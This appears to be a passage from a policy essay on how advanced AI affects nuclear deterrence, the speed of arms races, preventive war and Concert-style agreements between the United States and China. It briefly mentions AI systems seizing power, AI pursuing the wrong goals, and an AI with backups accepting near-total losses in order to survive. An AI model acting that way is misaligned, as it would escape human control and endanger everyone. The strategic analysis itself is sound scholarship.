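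A frightened state could also make its deterrent harder to defeat in ways that endanger everyone. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch, or building a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels it at regular intervals. Missile lorries that drive faster to avoid satellites will have more accidents. These measures could protect a state against a deliberate first strike but make accidental war more likely.

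### Does AI have a second strike of its own?

So far, the weaker state has relied on nuclear weapons for its ability to retaliate. It would be better off if its AI could also survive an attack and then do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Most plans for protecting AI deal only with surviving the attack.

Spreading data centres over many sites should help against missiles. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dispersal is less useful against a cyberattack, because one flaw in shared software could expose every site. Even if data centres survive, a country that wants to retaliate with them still needs a way to use them to hurt the attacker.

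Copies of models are even easier to protect. A trained model is a file, and a government could store copies in a dozen bunkers at little cost. But a model can't do anything without chips to run it. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each running ten AI agents, and an attack leaves it with 1,000 chips. It can now run 10,000 agents instead of a million, however many backups it has. If its rival still runs a million, the surviving agents are outnumbered a hundred to one. They could still do some damage, especially if they had broken into the rival's networks before the war. By contrast, if a missile submarine escapes a first strike, its warheads are as destructive as before.

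Allies could lend computing power, but a peacetime promise to do so might not be believable, because they would have to keep it after seeing what happened to their partner, when the attacker could threaten them too. Allies with nuclear weapons may be more useful. Pimpale notes that an attacker of the United States might also have to disarm Britain and France, though nobody can be sure that those two countries would fight.

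The ability to rebuild also gives an attacker less reason to strike, but rebuilding does little to punish the attacker. New data centres take months or years to build, and a state that has lost its chips may also have lost access to the factories that make them. Its rival would keep improving its AI in the meantime.

A power that falls behind in AI could still retaliate by other means, such as missile strikes on the attacker's data centres, cyberattacks prepared in advance, trade sanctions or nuclear weapons. A state can threaten these even if it has no working AI. But such threats are weakest against attacks that are small or hard to trace. The nearest thing to an AI second strike is therefore a combination of resilient AI, which reduces what an attacker can gain, and other weapons that can be used to punish the attacker.

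### Riding out the attack

The fullest plan of this kind is Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can). In Cold War planning, riding out an attack meant absorbing it before deciding how to respond. The strategy would make American AI more resilient and prepare the armed forces to counter whatever new weapons a rival's AI produced. It aims to avoid disaster and keep as many options as possible, whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

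According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critique on a blog, the plan includes hardened and dispersed sites, spare capacity, protection for important staff, an agency to develop countermeasures quickly and a national centre for intelligence on AI. The critique doubts that this would be cheap, and suggests that China might see the preparations as a sign that the United States planned to break away from its rivals. It also argues that the plan contradicts itself by saying that governments can't reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI, while relying on the new centre to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. The contradiction seems less serious than the critique suggests, because a fleet of new drones has to leave a factory, which makes it easier to detect than an algorithm.

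The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that AI might improve itself so fast that resilience would only delay defeat. A rival could leave the data centres running and develop weapons that made them irrelevant. Frelinger and Mueller's second element, countering those weapons, therefore matters more than the first. Like the nuclear argument, it depends on which side advances faster.

### The price of a first strike

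The economist Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a simple formula to compare the nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. Suppose a first strike has an up-front cost *I* and a probability *π* of disarming the victim. If it works, the attacker wins a prize *V*. If it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. Waiting preserves the peace and is worth 0. Attacking is worthwhile if

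*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > 0,

so the prize has to be greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

In the AI race, the first state to deploy AGI wins *V* with probability *π*, which is now the chance that the AI stays under control. The state that waits then gets nothing. If the AI does not stay under control, both states suffer *D*. The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, is therefore the same for both and cancels out when a state compares deploying first with waiting. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. This table uses *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10.

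| Chance of success (*π*) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.9 | About 122 | About 11 |

The nuclear column shows how much a survivable force helps deter a first strike. If the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a prize about 75 times smaller is enough to make a strike attractive, even though failure would do the same damage.

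The last column shows why Tan calls part of the AI race a "suicide region". If *V* is 100 and *π* is 0.5, deploying AGI is worth 50 − 500 − 10 = −460, while letting the rival deploy it is worth −500. Both states would be better off if neither deployed it, but each prefers to deploy first. Tan concludes that the AI race has no credible second strike, and that fear of catastrophe will not slow it.

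This depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the loser keeps nothing. If the loser keeps a share *S* of the prize, the threshold becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). At even odds, it rises from 20 to 100 if *S* is 0.4, and there is no reason to rush if *S* is 0.5. A state whose nuclear weapons still protected its territory would keep something important, so Fearon and Tan can't both be right about how much a state would lose by coming second.

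The other assumption is that the rival will certainly deploy if this state waits. Tan's nuclear formula assumes the opposite, that a rival left alone will keep the peace. To compare the two fairly, let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys anyway. If the loser keeps nothing and mutual waiting is worth 0, the threshold for AGI becomes

(*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

At even odds, this is 20 if the rival is certain to deploy (*q* = 1), 120 if *q* is 0.9, 520 if *q* is 0.5, and 1,020 if the rival will wait (*q* = 0). The last figure is the same as in the nuclear case. Much of the difference between the two columns therefore comes from what each side expects the other to do. A nuclear state that was sure its enemy was about to strike would also see little value in waiting, as Schelling's model of surprise attack showed.

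Other models leave more room for restraint. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 report for RAND found that both sides can have reason to cooperate if the harm from losing control of AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's result is best read as a warning about what happens once each side no longer expects the other to show restraint.

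The threat of nuclear retaliation could still restrain the winner of such a race once it had built its AI. A government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over a foreign company switching on a new model, but it can if the model's owner tries to conquer it. Nuclear weapons therefore do little to deter anyone from building powerful AI, but much more to deter them from using it for conquest. If leaders expected that deterrence to hold, they would also see less to gain from being first.

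Deterrence depends on the attacker having something it can't bear to lose. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI system with well-protected backups might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its side if it could rebuild from the rest. The author agreed, and added that a government might also worry less about its citizens once machines did their work. If such changes cut *D* from 1,000 to 100, the prize needed for a first strike at even odds would fall from 1,020 to 120, even if the victim's weapons were as safe as before.

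## Whether AI moves too fast for rivals to respond

A balance of power takes time to work. Governments have to notice that a rival is pulling ahead, agree on a response, and raise armies or build weapons before the leader is too strong to stop. Whether AI powers could do this depends on how fast one side's power can grow and how fast the others can respond.

### How long rivals took in the past

| What changed | How others responded | Time taken |
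|---|---|---|
| Louis XIV's grandson inherited Spain, November 1700 | England, Austria and the Dutch Republic allied in September 1701 and declared war in May 1702 | 10 months to ally, 18 to declare war |
| France began mass conscription, August 1793 | All the other great powers fought France together from August 1813 | 20 years |
| Napoleon returned from exile, 1 March 1815 | Four great powers renewed their alliance on 25 March and defeated him by 18 June | 24 days to ally, 3½ months to win |
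| Russia ordered full mobilisation, 30 July 1914 | Germany ordered preliminary measures the next day | 19 hours |
| The United States tested an atomic bomb, July 1945 | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 | 4 years |
| The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, November 1952 | The Soviet Union tested a smaller one of a different design in August 1953, and a comparable design in November 1955 | 9 months, then 3 years |

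The governments that responded fastest had prepared to do so. When Napoleon returned, the other powers had large armies ready, and their representatives were still together at the Congress of Vienna. In 1914 the general staffs only had to carry out plans they had already written, though this left ministers little time to think.

Building something new took much longer. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but Soviet engineers still needed four years, largely because they had to find uranium and build a reactor. The Soviet Union survived the delay because the American arsenal also grew slowly. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs.

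### How fast AI models are improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then finds the task length at which an AI model would succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks.

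METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job a person could do in 27 hours, because the tasks have mostly involved software, with answers that a computer can check. Models do worse when a task needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

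How fast AI is improving is more certain than how capable it is. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but that errors in measuring how long tasks take humans could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Each doubling also doesn't represent an equal gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

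Work inside companies is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on METR's chart with data on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the chart implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data did and 41 times as long as Google's. But OpenAI's agents were improving quickly from this lower level. OpenAI gave them research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and estimated that they completed 46 per cent unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

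METR studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration, starting with the reasoning models of 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

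METR saw nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, less than a year away. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's public report.

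### What a lead of a few months is worth

The American companies' closest foreign rivals are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months on average. A year later the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. These estimates may understate the American lead because they leave out models that companies keep private.

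A seven-month lead is short compared with most of the delays in the table, but it matters more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, the leader's are twice as long as its rival's. If they double every 3.6 months, the leader's are almost four times as long.

The balance of power also depends on who speeds up. Suppose one company is seven months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not. A year later, it will be ahead by 19 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the gap in ability stays the same, and the rival reaches the leader's present level in three and a half months instead of seven. AI that speeds up research is therefore most dangerous to a balance of power if the leader can keep it to itself.

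Keeping a lead in AI may be difficult. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects weak security at the leading companies to let other states steal their models and stay close behind. He expects the main limit on those states to be how much computing power they have to run the stolen models. Rivals can also copy published methods or train their models on a stronger model's answers.

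Factories and institutions could slow the leader too. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes much. Brundage agrees that armed forces may adopt AI slowly, but expects competition to make such caution seem too great a disadvantage.

Slow production does not guarantee rivals enough time to respond. Suppose a leading power needs a year to invent a weapon and two years to manufacture it. Its rivals need six months to notice the project and agree on a response, and two years to build it. They are ready after 30 months, six months before the weapon is. If AI makes the invention ten times faster, the weapon is ready after about 25 months and the rivals are about five months late. Manufacturing still takes up nearly all the leader's time, but the rivals have lost most of the warning they had during the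 research stage. They would be just in time if they could notice the project and agree on a response within a month.

Some researchers think a speed-up this large is plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A cyberattack would not even require manufacturing. But negotiations between allies may still take as long as they did before, and the alliance against Louis XIV took ten months to negotiate.

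### When machines escalate before people can act

A crisis can escalate too fast for leaders to respond even if the balance of power is steady. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems start and escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening. One side's system might mistake a sensor reading for an attack and respond, and the other side's system would respond in turn. The same could happen if officials approved whatever their AI recommended. If each system takes ten seconds to respond, the two could make 60 moves in the ten minutes it takes to reach a leader by telephone.

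The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. A Chicago exchange's system halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The exchange could do this because all its traders had to follow its rules, but under anarchy nobody can order two armies to pause. Each government would have to build delays into its own systems and hope that its rival had done the same.

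In 2025 Brundage saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare for this. He thought that existing hotlines might be too slow and that AI systems might not fear escalation as people do. Several countries have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. A weaker state losing ground might be tempted to automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimetr.

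A flash war can happen only if governments let machines use force without waiting for a person's approval, or if people stop questioning the machines' recommendations. Governments have the strongest reason to automate their defences against cyberattacks and drones, because a person may be too slow to stop these attacks. They have less reason to automate nuclear retaliation, unless AI makes their nuclear weapons much easier to destroy.

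### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects to lose the AI race may attack while it still can. The more power it expects to lose soon, the stronger its reason to fight now, as with Germany in 1914. Brundage warns of this danger and points out that the Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, whereas states' relative positions in AI can change within weeks or months.

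Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would do this. Besides the doubts MAIM's critics have raised about sabotage, they note that leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

They also worry that, because of Taiwan's chip factories, an AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war, even if neither side set out to fight over AI.

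A declining state is most tempted to attack preventively when power shifts too fast for it to catch up but slowly enough that it still has time to attack. If the shift takes twenty years, the state can usually find a better option than fighting, and if it takes days, the state may have lost before its leaders can decide. Greater speed therefore does not always make preventive attack more likely.

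### The case for getting there quickly

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long, uncertain approach to AGI would be more dangerous than a quick one. She argues that governments miscalculate when they don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend, or what would provoke them. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also hopes that AGI itself would show leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine before they tried it.

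Rendall and colleagues give her first point some support. Because AI is hard to count and test, two states could each enter a war expecting to win. One state, for example, might not know that its rival had already broken into its military networks.

The total risk of war depends partly on how long the dangerous period lasts. A 5 per cent annual risk adds up to about 40 per cent over ten years. If a faster race cut the period to three years, the total would be lower as long as the annual risk stayed below about 16 per cent. Kreps is therefore right if haste multiplies the annual risk by less than about three.

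Brundage thinks haste itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps, writing the same year, thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. METR's figures fit his forecast better than hers, though his may still prove too early if models remain weak at judgment.

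Kreps's argument also requires that governments can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She concedes that a state that reveals more than its rivals may put itself at a disadvantage. Competition gives companies a reason to hide their most informative data, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. A faster race could therefore shorten the uncertain period but also make it more uncertain.

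### How governments might decide

The speed of a government's response also depends on how much time its officials think they have. RAND explored this in Two Moonshots, a crisis exercise it ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise, in which participants advised an American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

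Participants had to judge whether these claims were believable, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Those who thought being first would bring an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

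Six runs of one scenario can't show how likely a real government is to choose either course. China's decision was also scripted, so the exercise provides little evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave. It is better evidence of which beliefs shape the choice. Officials who believe they must act at once may give up procedures that could catch a mistake.

Root used game theory to study the same rivalry. In the simplest version, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the United States and China each choose once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Both economies would grow most if both cooperated, but both choose sabotage. Root then added "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition made the rivalry worse. Cooperation became more promising only when the model included growing dangers to both sides, such as misuse or AI that pursued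 the wrong goals.

The result for repeated rounds is surprising because, in Jervis's account of the Concert, the prospect of future dealings gave the powers a reason to cooperate. The difference may arise because a victim can punish a cheat later only if the victim is still strong enough, which it would not be if cheating brought lasting dominance.

The conclusions of Root's model depend on its assumptions, which the model can't test. It has only two players, with no allies, smaller states or independent companies. It also has to assume how much each side would gain by being first, which the participants in RAND's exercise could not agree on.

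## Agreements among AI powers on the model of the Concert

In 2021 Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, of the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed a new concert of great powers to manage world affairs in general. In a summary for Project Syndicate, they named six members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together had about 70 per cent of the world's economic output and military spending. Senior envoys would work at a permanent headquarters, and four regional bodies, such as the African Union, would send delegations. The members would consult but not take binding decisions. They would agree not to use force to change borders or overthrow governments without an international consensus, but each could still act alone to protect its vital interests.

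Haass and Kupchan admitted that their concert would have to accept illiberal governments as legitimate and would leave most countries without a seat. In World Politics Review's *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*, a colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations replied that they were nostalgic for the nineteenth century and that their concert might create more problems than it solved. Their plan allowed an exception for vital interests, and within a year Russia invaded Ukraine, claiming to defend its own. They had explained how the powers would talk to each other but said much less about why the strongest would be content. The Congress of Vienna had dealt with that problem first, by dividing territory.

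A concert on AI might need only two members at its centre. Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China 15 per cent. The other four members of Haass and Kupchan's concert shared the remaining 10 per cent with the rest of the world.

### Why rivals might prefer a deal

People who want their country to race usually see the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with numbers for two states. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

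Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out most of the danger. A race could end in AI systems seizing power, a malicious group using AI to dominate the world, or a preventive war. It could also cause a series of smaller shocks that societies could not absorb, or lead people to gradually hand over control. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others.

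Suppose each state that races creates danger that lowers each state's payoff by 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 a state gets if both hold back. But if the rival races, racing too is worth −1 and holding back is worth −1.5. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Rousseau's stag hunt. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its rival's choice by cooperating.

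The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is less hopeful. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he thinks keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Mazarr's proposal, that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, would require less of them. He accepts that they trust each other too little for this promise to be enough, so he suggests that they also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He expects that few of the serious threats either government faces on the way to superintelligence will come from the other. If he is right, Washington and Beijing have a common enemy, somewhat as revolution was a common enemy for Europe's rulers after 1815.

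Each country could carry out the rest of Mazarr's plan, such as preparing to withstand attacks, on its own, so it would lose little if its rival cheated. But the rival may see heavy investment to avoid falling behind as racing. The plan also depends on AI progress being gradual, and Mazarr concedes that leaders might think differently if they saw a single threshold beyond which they could be defeated.

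### Can a leader prove that it would hold back?

A promise of restraint is hardest to believe when one side is about to become much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy their independence, which the paper calls "trampling". The aim is to keep rivals from starting a preventive war against the United States.

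In their models, a large sacrifice is not enough to reassure rivals. Suppose trampling its rivals is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to prevent the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and could trample its rivals later. Rivals therefore learn nothing from the sacrifice, since an aggressive leader would make any sacrifice that a restrained one would. A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better, but in this example it would have to be at least 100.

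Two things could weaken even a large penalty. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Governments also change, and a rival that trusts the current president may not trust the next, or may expect power to corrupt the current one.

The simplest measure is to make the promise in public, so that breaking it damages the leader's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy, and other governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them.

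AI companies could also train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help with conquest. This would be some evidence of good intentions but not a guarantee, because training sometimes fails and anyone who has the model's files can easily reverse it. A rival would also have to rule out secret models without the restriction. Even a model that refused to attack anyone might help invent a weapon that could be used without the model.

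Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, which would make it harder for the president to decide on one in secret. But a law requiring this might not cover an attack by AI systems if it copied an earlier bill, which defined a significant conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within a day.

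Patell and Guest also describe more drastic measures. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control. Americans could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Since the chips would stay there indefinitely, an aggressive US government could not wait to get them back. It might try to recapture them, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as its intended victim.

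The United States could also build weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy attacks first. Both sides would have a reason to deceive the sensors that detect an attack, the owner to unlock its weapons and the enemy to keep them locked. A missile that shuts down when it enters a particular country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. Neither design would reassure a rival if the United States kept enough ordinary weapons to attack with.

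The United States could even install a device that would cut the power to its military data centres if it struck first. But an enemy could then disable American forces by faking evidence of an American attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a similar automatic penalty, since UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures as drastic as the device today.

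Weaker measures may still be useful, because a rival does not have to be certain of American restraint to hold off from attacking. It has reason to attack only if it thinks that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will achieve it, and that the United States would then trample others. Suppose the rival considers being trampled three times as bad as fighting a preventive war. It should then attack if it puts the chance of being trampled above a third. If it gives each of the three steps an 80 per cent chance, the combined chance is 51 per cent and it attacks. If American restraint lowers the chance of the third step to 50 per cent, the combined chance is 32 per cent and it waits. Such measures would not reassure a rival already sure of the worst, but few governments are likely to be that sure about a technology nobody has built.

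### What could take the place of territory

In Slantchev's account, the borders agreed at Vienna were partly self-enforcing, because a power that moved one would hurt a neighbour strong enough to resist. For an agreement among AI rivals to work the same way, they would have to divide something other than territory.

Computing power is the obvious candidate because others can count much of it. The naval treaty of 1922 set a precedent by fixing the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan grew to resent its share and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China is similarly unlikely to accept a fifth of America's computing power for long, nor is the United States likely to accept equality. American policy is to hold China back. AsiaOne reports that the best chip China may buy is the Nvidia H200, a second-tier chip, and that new rules also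 limit Chinese access to chips in other countries' data centres.

A fair division of computing power could also become unfair without anyone breaking the treaty. Suppose the treaty gives one state 60 units and another 40, and the second state's researchers then double what each chip can do. The second state now has the equivalent of 80 units to the first state's 60.

A fixed percentage of AI's profits would grow in value as the profits grew. States would also have less reason to race if the loser kept something, as a variation on Tan's model showed. But the leader would have to keep paying after the others had lost the power to force it to. It could instead hand over chips or trained models in advance, but these would strengthen its rivals, so it may be unwilling to do so.

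A guarantee that each state will keep its territory and its government seems the most durable of the three. The leader gives up relatively little by offering it, because a country with the best AI can grow rich without conquering anyone, and the weaker state will value its independence however fast technology changes. Nuclear powers can also partly enforce the guarantee through deterrence, as long as their weapons can survive an attack. States without nuclear weapons would have much less protection. Rivals would disagree about whether a cyberattack, or a campaign to influence an election, broke the guarantee.

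The borders of 1815 suited the great powers for about forty years. The time horizons of AI models grow about tenfold a year at the rate METR measured in 2026. Governments might therefore have to renegotiate a division of computing power almost every time they met, and each time the side that was gaining could ask for more.

### Who would have to agree

Private companies own the leading American models. Segal reports that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do. Washington can still pressure the companies. After a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though the armed forces were using its Claude model in operations in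 Iran. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party controls its companies more firmly.

Foreign governments may not distinguish between a country's private companies and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. China would probably hold the US government responsible for an American company's actions, so companies don't need to be members of a concert as long as their governments can make them comply. Governments would also need to learn about accidents sooner than Hugging Face learned whose models had attacked it.

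Smaller states depend on AI systems that others control. A company could cut off a weak state's access in a quarrel over taxes, and the state could do little to retaliate. Some governments hope to reduce this dependence by developing their own chips, data centres or talent, and others are choosing partners. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Two great powers could easily make rules for all these states, as the Concert did for Saxony and Belgium. But any limit on making advanced chips would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, which has ASML's lithography machines, and Taiwan, which has TSMC's factories.

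AI systems could also become parties to such agreements if they controlled resources and acted without human direction, but it is unclear what would make their promises believable. A state has territory to lose and usually has one government that can speak for it, whereas an AI system can run as thousands of copies, and its successor might not honour its agreements. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can build a safe way of living with AI only if a global security system keeps competing actors stable enough to allow it. That is a reason for governments to reach agreements with each other before they seek any with AI systems.

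### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both also endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that the two leaders meant different things by the term.

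In Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Both statements describe the dialogue as a chance to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

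After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls more broadly for AI to remain under human control. Trump opposed global regulation of AI during the visit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

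Two wider efforts began the same month. On 21 November governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat (2026) reports that the United States wanted a slower path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) said Britain would pursue it while leading the G20 in 2027.

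| Arrangement | What it obliges governments to do |
|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views |
| US–China incident channel | Set up the channel; no published rule says what they must report |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Keep a person involved in major military operations; Bessent described no way to check |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Have experts draft a text within two years; it may not be binding |
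| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet |

The Concert of Europe had few written rules either, so the lack of a treaty need not prevent AI powers from cooperating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) argues for regular contact, which the Concert's ambassadors had. But the Concert also had a rule that no power should change Europe's borders without consulting the others. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly promised to consult the other before taking a step that would alarm it, such as handing AI research over to AI systems. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

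The UN conference works by consensus, so one determined government can block a decision, whereas members of the Concert could go ahead without a power that disagreed.

The promise to keep people involved in military decisions comes closest to a shared limit on AI. Both governments give up little by keeping it while their officers still want to make these decisions themselves, but they will give up more if AI makes wars too fast for people to follow. The promise is also very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.
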